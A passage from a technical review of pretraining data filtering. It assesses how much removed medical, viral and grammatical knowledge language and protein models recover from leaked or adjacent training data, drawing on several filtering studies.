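| Strict | Milder, with replacement | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Milder | Milder | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Milder | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

(O'Brien and colleagues report two slightly different sets of multiple-choice scores, so these differ by up to 0.7 points from the ones quoted earlier.)

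The extra biology text did not restore the removed knowledge. The model with replacement scored slightly lower than the strictly filtered one on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the cloze test. With 868 questions, two models with equal knowledge would often score two points apart by chance, so neither difference is strong evidence of a real gap. On MMLU, the model with replacement scored within 0.1 points of the baseline, while the strictly filtered model scored 1.7 points below it. The replacement text therefore seems to have preserved ordinary knowledge.

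That MMLU gain warrants some caution because the table has only one model per filter. The model with replacement also scored 54% on a reading test where the baseline scored 47%, and nothing about biology explains a gap that large. Differences of a point or two between these models could also have causes unrelated to biology.

The low threshold also limits what the comparison can show about adjacent content. A document had to look almost certainly harmless to pass the filter, so the biology that was added back was probably only loosely related to the target. Borderline documents, such as a general review with a few paragraphs on a dangerous organism, would mostly have stayed out. Those documents are the most likely to help a model rebuild the capability, and they also make it hardest to tell adjacent content from leakage.

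Roland and colleagues varied the range of related text in their children's stories instead of its amount. Using their method of storing each removed topic in a module that can be switched off, they increased the number of removed topics from 4 to 20. The number of other topics fell from 44 to 28, but these still made up 80% of the training text. The compute ratio on the removed topics stayed between about 0.65 and 0.74 and rose slightly. One reason is that each removed topic had a smaller share of the text, so there was less to learn about it. Still, a small model seems to learn nearly as much about storytelling from 28 topics as from 44.

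### Filtering words instead of pages

Rathi and Radford varied the strength of a filter more finely by adjusting the thresholds of their medical classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At each setting, they trained one 521-million-parameter model with whole documents filtered and another with individual tokens filtered, then measured each model's loss on medicine and on biology. Both losses rose as the filter got stricter, but for any given loss on medicine, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering.

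The reason is that medical and biological text appear in the same documents. If a 1,000-word article on bacteria contains 50 words about treating infections, a document filter must either keep those 50 words or discard the other 950 words of biology with them, while a token filter removes only the 50. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work on cleaning web text, which found that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

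The harmless pages that a document filter deletes are also the ones that look most like medicine, and many of those are about biology. Lowering the threshold therefore removes closely related text before it removes pages on history or sport.

These results also suggest that knowing more biology restores little medical knowledge. If it restored much, the models trained with token filtering should have had trouble staying equally bad at medicine while predicting biology better, but they consistently did both. The measure may explain part of this, since token filtering never trains a model to predict the flagged medical words and so raises medical loss directly. The comparison therefore can't show that the additional biology was useless for medicine.

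Rathi and Radford also tested how far a very aggressive filter can make up for a poor classifier. They trained models of several sizes, up to 521 million parameters, with loss masking at different thresholds. Stricter thresholds hurt performance on everything, but in large enough models they gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. They attribute this to an aggressive filter removing nearly all of the medical text but only part of the other text, which leaves enough for a large model to learn the permitted subjects.

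This argument depends on large models being able to learn a subject from less text, but that ability also helps them learn medicine from the text the filter misses. The filter works because it leaves much less medicine than biology. If a collection has 100 million tokens of each, and the filter removes 98% of the medicine and 50% of the biology, the model has 2 million tokens of medicine and 50 million of biology to learn from. That sort of difference was enough at the model sizes tested, but the aggressive filter would be pointless if a model could learn a subject well from only 2 million tokens.

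### How much a leak is worth

In Rathi and Radford's test with randomly flipped labels, the compute slowdown on medicine followed a power law in the error rate. This means that raising the error rate from 11% to 22% reduces the slowdown by the same factor as raising it from 22% to 44%.

Some arithmetic shows why a good filter has the most to lose. If a classifier misses 2% of medical tokens and then one label in ten flips, the missed share becomes

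$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.116$$

which is almost six times as much leaked medicine. If the classifier already missed 20%, the same flips would raise the share to 26%, an increase of less than a third.

Errors in a classifier's training labels do less harm than errors in its output. Rathi and Radford trained a token classifier on document-level labels, so that every word in a medical document counted as medical. Filtering with it was only marginally less effective than filtering with a classifier trained on word-by-word labels. A classifier can average out labeling mistakes over many examples, but any medical text it misses stays in the model's training data.

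Roland and colleagues tested a much larger leak by hiding half of the labels from their filter, which then treated half of the text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp as general text. Their model had 400 million parameters. At that size, each subject has about 20 million tokens, so about 10 million per subject got through. The filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the four subjects.

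Isolating the effect of leakage requires comparing that figure with the ratio for a model trained on none of the specialist text. In the 200-million-parameter comparison, that ratio was 0.61, and it tends to fall as models grow, so about 0.6 is a reasonable upper estimate. General language skill and adjacent content would then account for at most 0.6, and the leaked half of the specialist text for roughly another 0.25. By this estimate, the first half of the text closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline, and the second half closed the remaining 40%.

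A second result from the same experiment fits this estimate. A model trained with Roland and colleagues' own method on the same half-labelled text had a ratio of 0.60 with its specialist modules switched off. They think that once labelled examples have made a module specialize, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that module too, so switching it off removes much of what the model learned from the leak. If so, 0.60 should be close to the ratio the model would have had without a leak. However, they haven't confirmed this mechanism, and they had to change the sizes of the modules for this test.

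At this size, a ratio of 0.6 probably reflects the baseline's limited knowledge of these subjects more than what general text teaches. The leaked text is also unusually informative. A real classifier would mostly miss documents that are hard to recognize, but the missing labels here were not concentrated in those documents.

Shilov and colleagues measured the value of leaked text more directly, using children's stories in English and Spanish. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. The resulting curve converts any loss on Spanish into the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach it. A filter lost much of its effect when it missed even a small percentage of the Spanish stories.

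The researchers used the curve to evaluate selective gradient masking, an alternative to filtering that reserves a small part of the model for the target domain. Labelled target text can change only that part, and developers set its parameters to zero after training. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. The 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

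The same kind of curve could measure the effect of adjacent content. Researchers could use it to convert a filtered model's loss into an equivalent number of target-text tokens, then compare that with the number known to have leaked. If a model performed as if it had trained on 5 million tokens when only 1 million had leaked, something else in its training text would have to account for the difference. English and Spanish stories are convenient for this test because they are easy to tell apart. For biology and medicine, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a leaked token.

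On Wikipedia, selective gradient masking left a compute ratio of 1% on biology, lower than either filter, although the model was trained on all the articles on biology, medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the biology found in articles with other labels, which filters leave in place but their method mostly diverts to the reserved part of the model. If they are right, some of the 4% to 5% that remained after filtering came from this leakage, and adjacent content contributed even less than the earlier estimate suggests.

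Another possible explanation is that zeroing part of a network does damage beyond removing what that part had learned. When the researchers retrained this model on biology, its loss at first fell faster than that of the model with the narrow filter. They conclude that zeroing may have removed some of the biology only superficially. The 1% figure is also an extrapolation, because the smallest baseline they trained used nearly 2% of the largest one's compute.

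### Whether false biology can teach true biology

Some related text raises test scores even though there is no obvious way it could have taught the model anything. The clearest case is the false biology that O'Brien and colleagues mixed into the final stage of training, which often raised their filtered models' scores. They made two versions, one radically altered and full of school-level cell biology, and the other with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The models seemed slightly slower to relearn the subject afterwards, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that adding the false documents worked better than filtering alone.

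The researchers suspect that the models only became better at spotting which answer looks right. That is plausible, because a model that wasn't trained on the vocabulary can't distinguish a reasonable answer from an odd one, and even nonsense about cells teaches some vocabulary.

But the documents may also have taught the models something true. A paper rewritten with errors that only an expert would notice has to keep most of its content. It can give the wrong function for a protein and still correctly show which organism the protein belongs to, which other proteins it occurs with and which methods are used to study it. O'Brien and colleagues say that false text can't teach correct facts "if done correctly", but subtly rewriting thousands of papers may not meet that condition. This explanation is weaker for the radically altered version, which would have kept much less of the original.

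If the models had only become better at using cues, the gains should be largest on the 405 questions that other models could guess from the options, and should mostly disappear on the cloze test, which never shows the options together. If the gains came from true facts, they should appear on both.

False documents could also serve as a control in studies of adjacent content. Researchers could give one filtered model accurate text on an adjacent subject and another the same text with its claims scrambled. Both would learn the vocabulary and style, so any advantage the first model had would have to come from the accurate claims.

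## Protein and genome models trained without viruses

The experiments on text depend on someone's judgement of which subjects are closely related. Chemistry is presumably closer to biology than history is, but nobody can say by how much. For proteins, researchers can measure how closely two sequences are related.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long. Nearly all proteins use the same 20 kinds of amino acid, and biologists write each kind as a letter. A protein language model trains on millions of proteins written this way, with some letters hidden, and learns to predict the hidden letters from the rest. To do this well, it has to learn which letters tend to occur together, which depends on how proteins fold and what they do. Loss is defined as it is for text, so a model that gave all 20 letters the same probability would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0.

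Proteins that descend from a common ancestor often keep the same letters in the same positions. A program can line up two sequences and calculate the share of positions that match, which biologists call sequence identity. The database also records which organism each sequence came from, so a filter can identify viral sequences without relying on a classifier's prediction.

### Nested filters at five model sizes

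Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used both kinds of information to build filters. The team, which included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained protein language models with the same design as the ESM-2 family. ESM-2 is a useful test case because developers often adapt it. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, about one in five of the 1,196 models in its database build on an existing model, most commonly ESM-2.

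The training data came from UniRef50, a public collection of about 50 million proteins, each representing a group of similar ones. Each of the four filters removed everything the narrower ones did.

| Removed | Sequences | Share of data | Rise in loss on viral proteins (650 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% | 0.102 |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | 130,503 | 0.26% | Not given as an average |
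| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% | 0.125 |
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.8% | 0.161 |

A close relative here is a non-viral protein with at least 30% sequence identity to a viral one over most of its length. UniRef50 merges proteins that are more than about 50% identical, so most of these relatives probably had between 30% and 50% identity to the viral protein.

The models had from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and all trained on about 315 billion tokens, each a single letter. Removing all viruses from the training data raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest. This gap widened even though, unlike in the text studies, the larger models trained on no more data than the small ones. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the baseline at every size.

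Longer training also increased the gap. With the widest filter, the 650-million-parameter model was 0.058 behind its baseline after 25,000 steps and 0.147 behind after 150,000, when training ended. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, and a run of that length would probably have produced a larger gap.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. They compared the predictions with laboratory experiments in which biologists had changed a protein one or a few letters at a time and measured how well it still worked. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured orderings of the mutations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

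From the smallest model to the largest, the baseline's average score on 31 viral experiments rose by 0.196. For models trained without any viruses, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On 186 non-viral experiments, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the baseline. The viral figure has a wide 95% interval, from 13% to 60%, because there are only 31 experiments and their results vary a lot. The interval for the non-viral figure is 96% to 103%.

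Larger filtered models were better at scoring mutations in viruses they had never trained on, though they probably improved with size much more slowly than their baselines. The text studies could not settle whether this happens, because their small models showed little ability on specialist tests. Below 650 million parameters, the filter made no detectable difference to mutation scores, and at those sizes the baselines had also learned little about viral mutations.

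Filtering reduced scores more on experiments that measured fitness (how well a protein or virus functions) than on those that measured stability. A plausible reason is that stability depends on chemistry common to all proteins, which a model can learn from cellular proteins, while a viral protein's function depends more on features specific to viruses. The result is weak because the two groups of experiments cover different proteins and only six of the viral experiments measured stability.

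Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance.

### What the relatives supplied

The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but the loss gap was only about 1.6 times as large (0.161 versus 0.102). Per sequence, the first 56,000 removals widened the gap about 70 times as much as the next 2.3 million. The choice of test proteins exaggerates this contrast, because human-infecting viruses supplied 43% of the viral test sequences but only 13% of the viral sequences in the training data.

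Of the additional 2.3 million sequences, about 379,000 came from other viruses, and removing them widened the gap by 0.023. The remaining 1.9 million were the non-viral relatives, and removing them widened it by another 0.036.

That last step gives the comparison that the substitutability formula calls for, between a model trained without the target and one trained without the target or its closest neighbours. Applying the formula to Maiwald and colleagues' losses at each size gives the following shares:

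| Parameters | Gap with relatives kept | Gap with relatives removed | Share of the benefit that relatives supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | Too small to measure |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | Too small to measure |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | 33% |

Larger models gained more from the same relatives, which is fairly direct evidence that substitution grows with model size. The filter also became more effective as models grew, because the baseline gained even more from the viral sequences than the filtered model gained from the relatives. The trend rests on one training run per model and one design, so it would be unwise to extend it to much larger models.

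These shares count only close relatives. Even the model with the widest filter trained on 47 million other proteins, from which it learned a great deal that also applies to viruses. On a separate set of viral proteins, its loss at 650 million parameters was about 2.34, compared with 2.19 for the baseline and 3.0 for uniform guessing. By this measure, it kept about four-fifths of the baseline's advantage over guessing, although some of this is only knowledge of which amino acids are common.

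Relatives helped more on a task that depends on a protein's shape. The researchers tested how well the models' internal activity revealed which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses reduced precision on viral proteins by 1.7 percentage points, and removing both the viruses and the relatives reduced it by 3.6. The relatives therefore provided about half of the benefit. They were probably better substitutes here because related proteins usually fold in similar ways even after most of their letters have changed.

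The relatives also seem to have helped more with phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Maiwald and colleagues grouped phages with unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses raised the loss on this group by 0.029. The loss was 0.068 higher with the widest filter than with the narrowest, which left phages in the training data. If the narrowest filter did not raise the loss on this group, the relatives supplied about 57% of the benefit.

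Bacterial genomes often contain dormant phages, so some of these relatives may be phage genes that the database lists under the bacterium. Those genes would be leakage rather than adjacent content. The two are hard to tell apart even where relatedness can be measured.

### Whether one virus family can stand in for another

The two narrowest filters left many virus families in the training data. At 650 million parameters, the loss rose mainly for the removed families and changed little for the others. The largest rises among retained families occurred where there were few test sequences, so they may be noise. Training on the retained families did not make up for the missing ones, and the model's loss on the retained families had depended little on the removed ones.

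This is less surprising given that viruses do not all descend from one ancestor. Two virus families can have hardly any related proteins, while a viral protein can have close relatives in a bacterium or an animal. For a filter designer judging which proteins could best substitute for a missing virus family, ancestry may be a better guide than whether the proteins come from viruses.

The separation between families isn't complete. Loss on proteins from most human-infecting viruses was 0.098 higher with the widest filter than with the narrowest, although both filters removed those viruses. Training on other viruses, non-viral relatives or both must have lowered the loss with the narrowest filter, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

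Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the overall damage. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without any viruses, they accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. They also had the clearest fall in mutation scores, an average drop of 0.342 over six experiments. Those six experiments account for slightly more than half of the total fall across all 31.

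Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best, and filtering generally reduced performance more on families that model predicted better. The results of nine experiments on another virus family changed by only 0.018 on average, perhaps because baseline performance was already low, as with the small text models.

The damage to retroviruses is still puzzling, because their proteins have many relatives in cells. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) give the example of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme also encoded by stretches of DNA that copy themselves around plant and animal genomes. Among models trained on some viral sequences, they found that retroviruses were one of two viral families whose proteins became much easier to predict as models grew. They suggest that the cellular relatives caused this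 improvement.

Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models were trained on those relatives and still fell furthest behind on retroviruses, so the relatives were not enough by themselves. Perhaps they helped models that were also trained on retroviral sequences make better use of those sequences. Hernandez and colleagues saw something similar with Python. A model pretrained on a lot of English did as well with a little Python as a model without that pretraining did with several times as much.

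### Exclusions in released models

Developers of two biological models left viruses out of the training data as a safety measure. Evo 2 is a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on as many as 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Its training data included phages but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and they found no correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses.

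They take this as a sign that the exclusion worked, and it is at least consistent with that. But they don't describe a version of Evo 2 trained with those viruses, and viral proteins are hard to predict even for models trained on some of them, so the result can't show how much the exclusion reduced the model's ability.

ESM3-open is the openly released version of a later protein model in the ESM line. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses, as well as some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Maiwald and colleagues cite the developers' finding that removing this data substantially reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of viral mutations, with little loss on other proteins.

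### Why classification can survive when prediction does not

*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of DNA and RNA models, seems to show the opposite. It tested 66 models on tasks that included assigning viruses to their taxonomic groups and naming the type of host they infect. AIDO.DNA-7B, which the paper lists as having no viral sequences in its training data, did nearly as well as models trained on many viruses.

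The scores below range from 0 to 100 and average over all categories, weighting rare and common ones equally. The test viruses belonged to different genera from those used to train the classifiers.

| Model | Viruses in pretraining | Taxonomic group | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucaVirus | Many kinds | 75.9 | 84.6 |
| AIDO.DNA-7B | None | 69.9 | 80.7 |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | Phages only | 58.5 | 81.3 |
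| GENERator v2 (3 billion parameters, prokaryote version) | None | 9.2 | 25.9 |
| BiLSTM | No pretraining | 66.1 | 84.4 |

Ye and colleagues conjecture that AIDO.DNA-7B learned about viruses from the remnants they left in their hosts' genomes. Viruses do leave such remnants, and the idea is more credible because non-viral relatives were useful in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment. But the benchmark doesn't test the conjecture, which would require a second model trained on the same genomes with the remnants removed. Ye and colleagues also describe the training data as metagenomic, meaning DNA sequenced from mixed samples such as soil or seawater. Such samples usually contain viruses, so the model may instead have learned from viral sequences that leaked into its training data.

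The BiLSTM row suggests a simpler explanation. The BiLSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network, learned only from the labelled viral sequences supplied for the task. It came within four points of AIDO.DNA-7B on taxonomy and beat it on host prediction. On viruses discovered after the training examples, the BiLSTM scored 54.7 on taxonomy and AIDO.DNA-7B scored 55.3.

Ye and colleagues fed each pretrained model's internal representation of a sequence into a small classifier, which they trained on labelled viruses. AIDO.DNA-7B therefore didn't need any prior information about viral groups. Its representation of DNA only had to preserve the differences between the groups, so that the classifier could learn them from the labelled examples. GENERator's scores show that not every model's representation did this.

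Maiwald and colleagues gave the models no such help in their mutation test. They took the scores directly from the probabilities each model assigned to each letter, so anything a model hadn't learned about viral proteins in pretraining hurt its performance.

Classification also requires much less information. Choosing one of the 319 virus families in the benchmark takes at most 8.3 bits, while specifying a protein 300 letters long can take up to about 1,300. A few broad features of a sequence, such as how often certain letters occur, may be enough to place it in a family, but they won't determine which letter belongs at a given position.

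A protein's unfamiliarity to a model can be a clue that the protein is viral. Bigot and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 20 for a model that guesses uniformly among the amino acids. For one 600-million-parameter model, median perplexity was 3.2 on proteins from cells and 15.3 on viral proteins. It was only 5.3 on cellular proteins published after the model's release, so the model predicted new proteins well as long as they resembled the cellular ones it had trained on. Its training data included some viral proteins but consisted mostly of cellular ones.

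The largest source of variation in that model's internal representations closely followed perplexity. Cellular proteins lay towards one end, randomly shuffled sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between. Bigot and colleagues found a similar arrangement in ESM3-open. A simple classifier could separate viral from cellular proteins even though ESM3-open had not been trained on viruses. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could likewise pick out medical words they had never learned to use.

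Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, at least in models trained on some viruses. Bigot and colleagues compared two classifiers, each set to misclassify 1% of cellular proteins as viral. For a 6-billion-parameter model of this kind, the classifier using the model's internal representations identified 96.7% of viral proteins, while the one using perplexity alone identified 39.2%. The representations evidently contained other information about what makes a protein viral.

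A model can therefore score high on classification even if filtering has removed most of its ability to predict viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues' pairs of filtered and unfiltered models would allow a cleaner comparison than ViroBench, whose models differ in size and design as well as training data. If the same classifier did equally well with both models in a pair, leaving viruses out of the training data would have made no difference to classification.

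## Removing a grammatical construction or a language

Researchers can control training text for grammar in a way they can't for biology or medicine, because linguists can list which constructions share parts with which others, and software can find nearly every instance of a construction in a corpus. Researchers can delete one construction, train a small model on the remaining text, and test whether the model can tell correct uses of that construction from incorrect ones.

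Sentences that contain the construction are direct evidence for it. Indirect evidence is text that is relevant to the construction but doesn't contain it. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* that this distinction comes from research on how people learn their first language.

Most of these studies use BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

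### Fifteen constructions removed from Wikipedia

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, wrote 15 filters and applied each one separately to a Wikipedia corpus of 3 million sentences. They trained transformers, the design current language models use, and LSTMs, an older design that reads word by word and keeps a running memory. Each model had about 68 million parameters. They trained five models of each design on each of the 15 filtered corpora and the unfiltered one, for a total of 160 models.

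One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights". The model trained on the remaining text was then tested on whether "a sketch of lights" takes "doesn't appear" or "don't appear". It could still learn from other sentences that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, and from objects, as in "she bought a sketch of lights", that "sketch" is the main noun.

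| Test sentence (wrong form in brackets) | What the filter removed | LSTM, change in points | Transformer, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't (don't) appear | Subjects with a prepositional phrase | −23.2 | −7.9 |
| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain | "Ever", "any" and similar words after "only" | −6.9 | −29.3 |
| The dress (dresses) crumples | The test's nouns as subjects | −3.8 | −6.4 |
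| Tara thinks that she (herself) sounded like Wayne | Pronouns in this kind of position | About 0 | About 0 |

On the tests that matched each filter, scores fell by an average of 5.4 points for LSTMs and 4.6 for transformers, according to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), the doctoral thesis of Jaap Jumelet, who co-wrote the study. The filtered LSTMs still scored 66.7%, keeping roughly three-quarters of the baselines' above-chance score, and the filtered transformers scored 68.8%, keeping roughly four-fifths.

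Those averages make recovery look somewhat easier than it was, because some baseline models had barely learned the construction, so filtering couldn't take much away. The baselines in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) were transformers trained with the same recipe on the unfiltered text, and they scored only 55% on one of the 15 constructions and 31% on another.

Accuracy also doesn't show when a model has become less confident. If the right sentence goes from 20 times as probable as the wrong one to only twice as probable after filtering, accuracy stays the same. Patil and colleagues found that filtering generally narrowed this margin, and that accuracy persisted where the baseline model's margin had been wide.

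The researchers kept the filters narrow to see whether models would use related constructions. The filter for passives, for example, removed only passives of the verbs that appear in the test. In one case, the researchers had trouble identifying any related construction that could help. They removed phrases such as "at most six lakes" from object position, and the models still did fairly well at judging that such phrases don't belong under a negation.

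Words such as "any" and "ever" are a better test of what a model might learn from indirect evidence. They are normal after a negation, as in "Mary didn't eat any cookies", but "Mary ate any cookies" is ungrammatical. Most contexts that allow these words also let a reader infer a specific claim from a general one. If Mary didn't eat cookies, she didn't eat chocolate cookies, but if she did eat cookies, they may not have been chocolate.

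In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) studied negative polarity items, expressions such as "any" and "ever" that are normally limited to certain contexts, such as negation. They sorted these contexts into nine kinds and trained LSTMs on text with the expressions missing from one kind at a time. The models' accuracy on the held-out kind dropped only slightly. They then trained a model on text without any sentence containing any of 40 such expressions. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could still separate contexts that normally allow the expressions from those that don't with 95% accuracy, compared with 97% for the model trained on unfiltered text. The model had evidently learned the distinction, or something close to it, from other text.

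### "A beautiful five days"

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) also removed related constructions. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their corpus of 100 million words contained 2,448 of these phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances.

The test was stricter than BLiMP. To get an item right, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four damaged versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with a word missing. Random guessing would get 6.25% of items right. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without any of the phrases scored 47%, so the filtered models kept 64% of the full-corpus models' above-chance score.

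Leakage probably doesn't explain this. In a hand-checked sample, the search pattern found 17 of 18 instances, and the one it missed contained an apparent typo. To see what a larger leak could do, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the phrases with scrambled versions like "a five beautiful days". The models' scores on both word orders stayed almost the same.

The researchers then deleted one kind of related text at a time, along with the phrases themselves, and added other text so that every model trained on the same amount. They measured how probable the models found the correct phrases, after adjusting for word frequency and length. Two kinds of change did the most damage:

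- They removed expressions that treat a plural quantity as a single unit, such as "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time". The corpus had about 63,000 of these.
- They removed sentences until adjectives were no more common than numbers after "a" or "an". This affected about 572,000 instances.

Removing related expressions, such as those about measures, made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Removing as much random text as the largest of these removals had a smaller effect.

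The corpus had almost 16,000 phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which look most like the target, but removing them had almost no effect. A developer who widens a filter by deleting the text that most resembles the target could therefore miss the text that teaches the ability.

The related expressions mattered much less when the target phrases stayed in the training text. This supports the earlier objection that influence scores from an unfiltered model may understate the effect of related text.

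### Finding indirect evidence without guessing

Misra and Mahowald had to think of constructions that might matter, but Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find them. They ranked the training sentences by their estimated effect on a sample of test pairs for each of Patil and colleagues' 15 constructions. After setting aside the direct evidence, they trained new models without the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus).

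In all 15 cases, accuracy on other test pairs fell further than when 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency were removed. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one construction lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

The influential sentences resembled the target more in structure than in vocabulary. They met some of the filter's structural conditions 4.7 times as often as random sentences did, but their word overlap with the test sentences was only 15% to 33% higher. When the researchers removed sentences chosen for shared vocabulary instead, accuracy fell less.

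In another comparison, limited to the five constructions with enough direct evidence, removing 60,000 indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 direct ones. The comparison favours the indirect sentences, because the researchers picked the most influential of those but a random sample of the direct ones. They also left all the direct evidence in place when they removed the indirect evidence. Removing both together would show how heavily a filtered model depends on indirect evidence, which these drops don't.

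Models can also fail to use indirect evidence. Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into training text. Models learned that an invented word goes with "herself" from sentences with only a verb such as "loves" between the two, but not from sentences that also had a phrase such as "helping the child" in between. A real noun appears in thousands of sentences that show how it behaves, whereas everything a model knows about an invented word comes from the few sentences that contain it. In that respect, an invented word is more like an obscure technical term than a rule of grammar.

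### Filters that remove the words as well

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used some much broader filters than Patil and colleagues, who had removed words like "himself" only from particular positions. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence in which their search found such a word. They also trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, whereas earlier studies of this kind had used about 100 million or fewer.

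| Removed | Test sentence (wrong form in brackets) | Baseline | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | The boy hurt himself (herself) | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| "Any", "ever", "anymore" and similar words | I'm not playing (I'm playing) anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Questions with a noun after the question word | Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | There are few (all) cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |

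The first two results look like a near-complete loss, which is probably right for "himself". A model that has never trained on "herself" can't know that it goes with girls and women. The model may still have learned that such a word must match its subject, but the test can't detect this when the model doesn't know the words. Filtering out medical text causes the same problem.

The figure for "any" and "ever" depends on the scoring method. The researchers added up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence, which favours short sentences, and the ungrammatical sentence is often shorter because it lacks a word such as "not". When they averaged over tokens, the filtered model scored 91% and the baseline 99%. They consider the 91% misleading because averaging favours long sentences. The true effect of the filter probably lies between the two results, and it would be hard to measure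 precisely with only 100 test pairs.

For the question pattern, the baseline score was not far above chance, so filtering could not lower it much. For the quantifiers, a hand check showed that the filter caught only 78% of instances. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the score is high because of the missed instances and because the construction is easy to learn. All the results come from a single training run per model.

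### Removing the text that joins two languages

A whole language is harder to remove than a construction, because traces of it turn up in text that is mostly in another language. GPT-2 learned its French from such traces, and *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) showed that the problem is general. In common English corpora, less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but that still came to hundreds of millions of tokens. Good language classifiers make errors at about that rate, so better filtering would not easily have removed this text.

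They also found that models did better in a language the more of it their "English" training text contained. This suggests that much of what looked like transfer from English was learned from text in those other languages. The correlation doesn't show how much, because the languages that appear most often in English corpora may also be the ones most similar to English.

Another approach keeps both languages and removes only the documents that contain both, so the model still trains on all the other text in each language but lacks text that connects them. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs that had been included unintentionally in the training data of Google's PaLM. They then trained smaller models without this bilingual text. Translation got substantially worse, but less so in larger models.

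*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar experiment that removed documents with more than one language, which made up 2% of the training data. Translation quality fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Most of the drop came from losing documents that give the same content in both languages, which were 14% of the mixed documents, or about 0.3% of all the training data.

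Performance on other tasks that involve two languages barely changed in that experiment. The researchers explain this using the models' internal representations, where removing the mixed documents disrupted the matching of individual words across languages but left sentences with the same meaning largely aligned. That makes sense if sentence meaning depends on patterns that recur in every language, while the link between a word and its translation is mostly arbitrary.

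Separate English and French texts still contain some information about which words correspond. "Dog" and "chien" both appear near words for barking, leads and vets, each in its own language. The systems that beat GPT-2 at translating French without having seen translated examples had to rely on such clues. So even when the score dropped to 9.8 BLEU, the remaining text contained information about translation that ordinary pretraining at that scale didn't fully extract.

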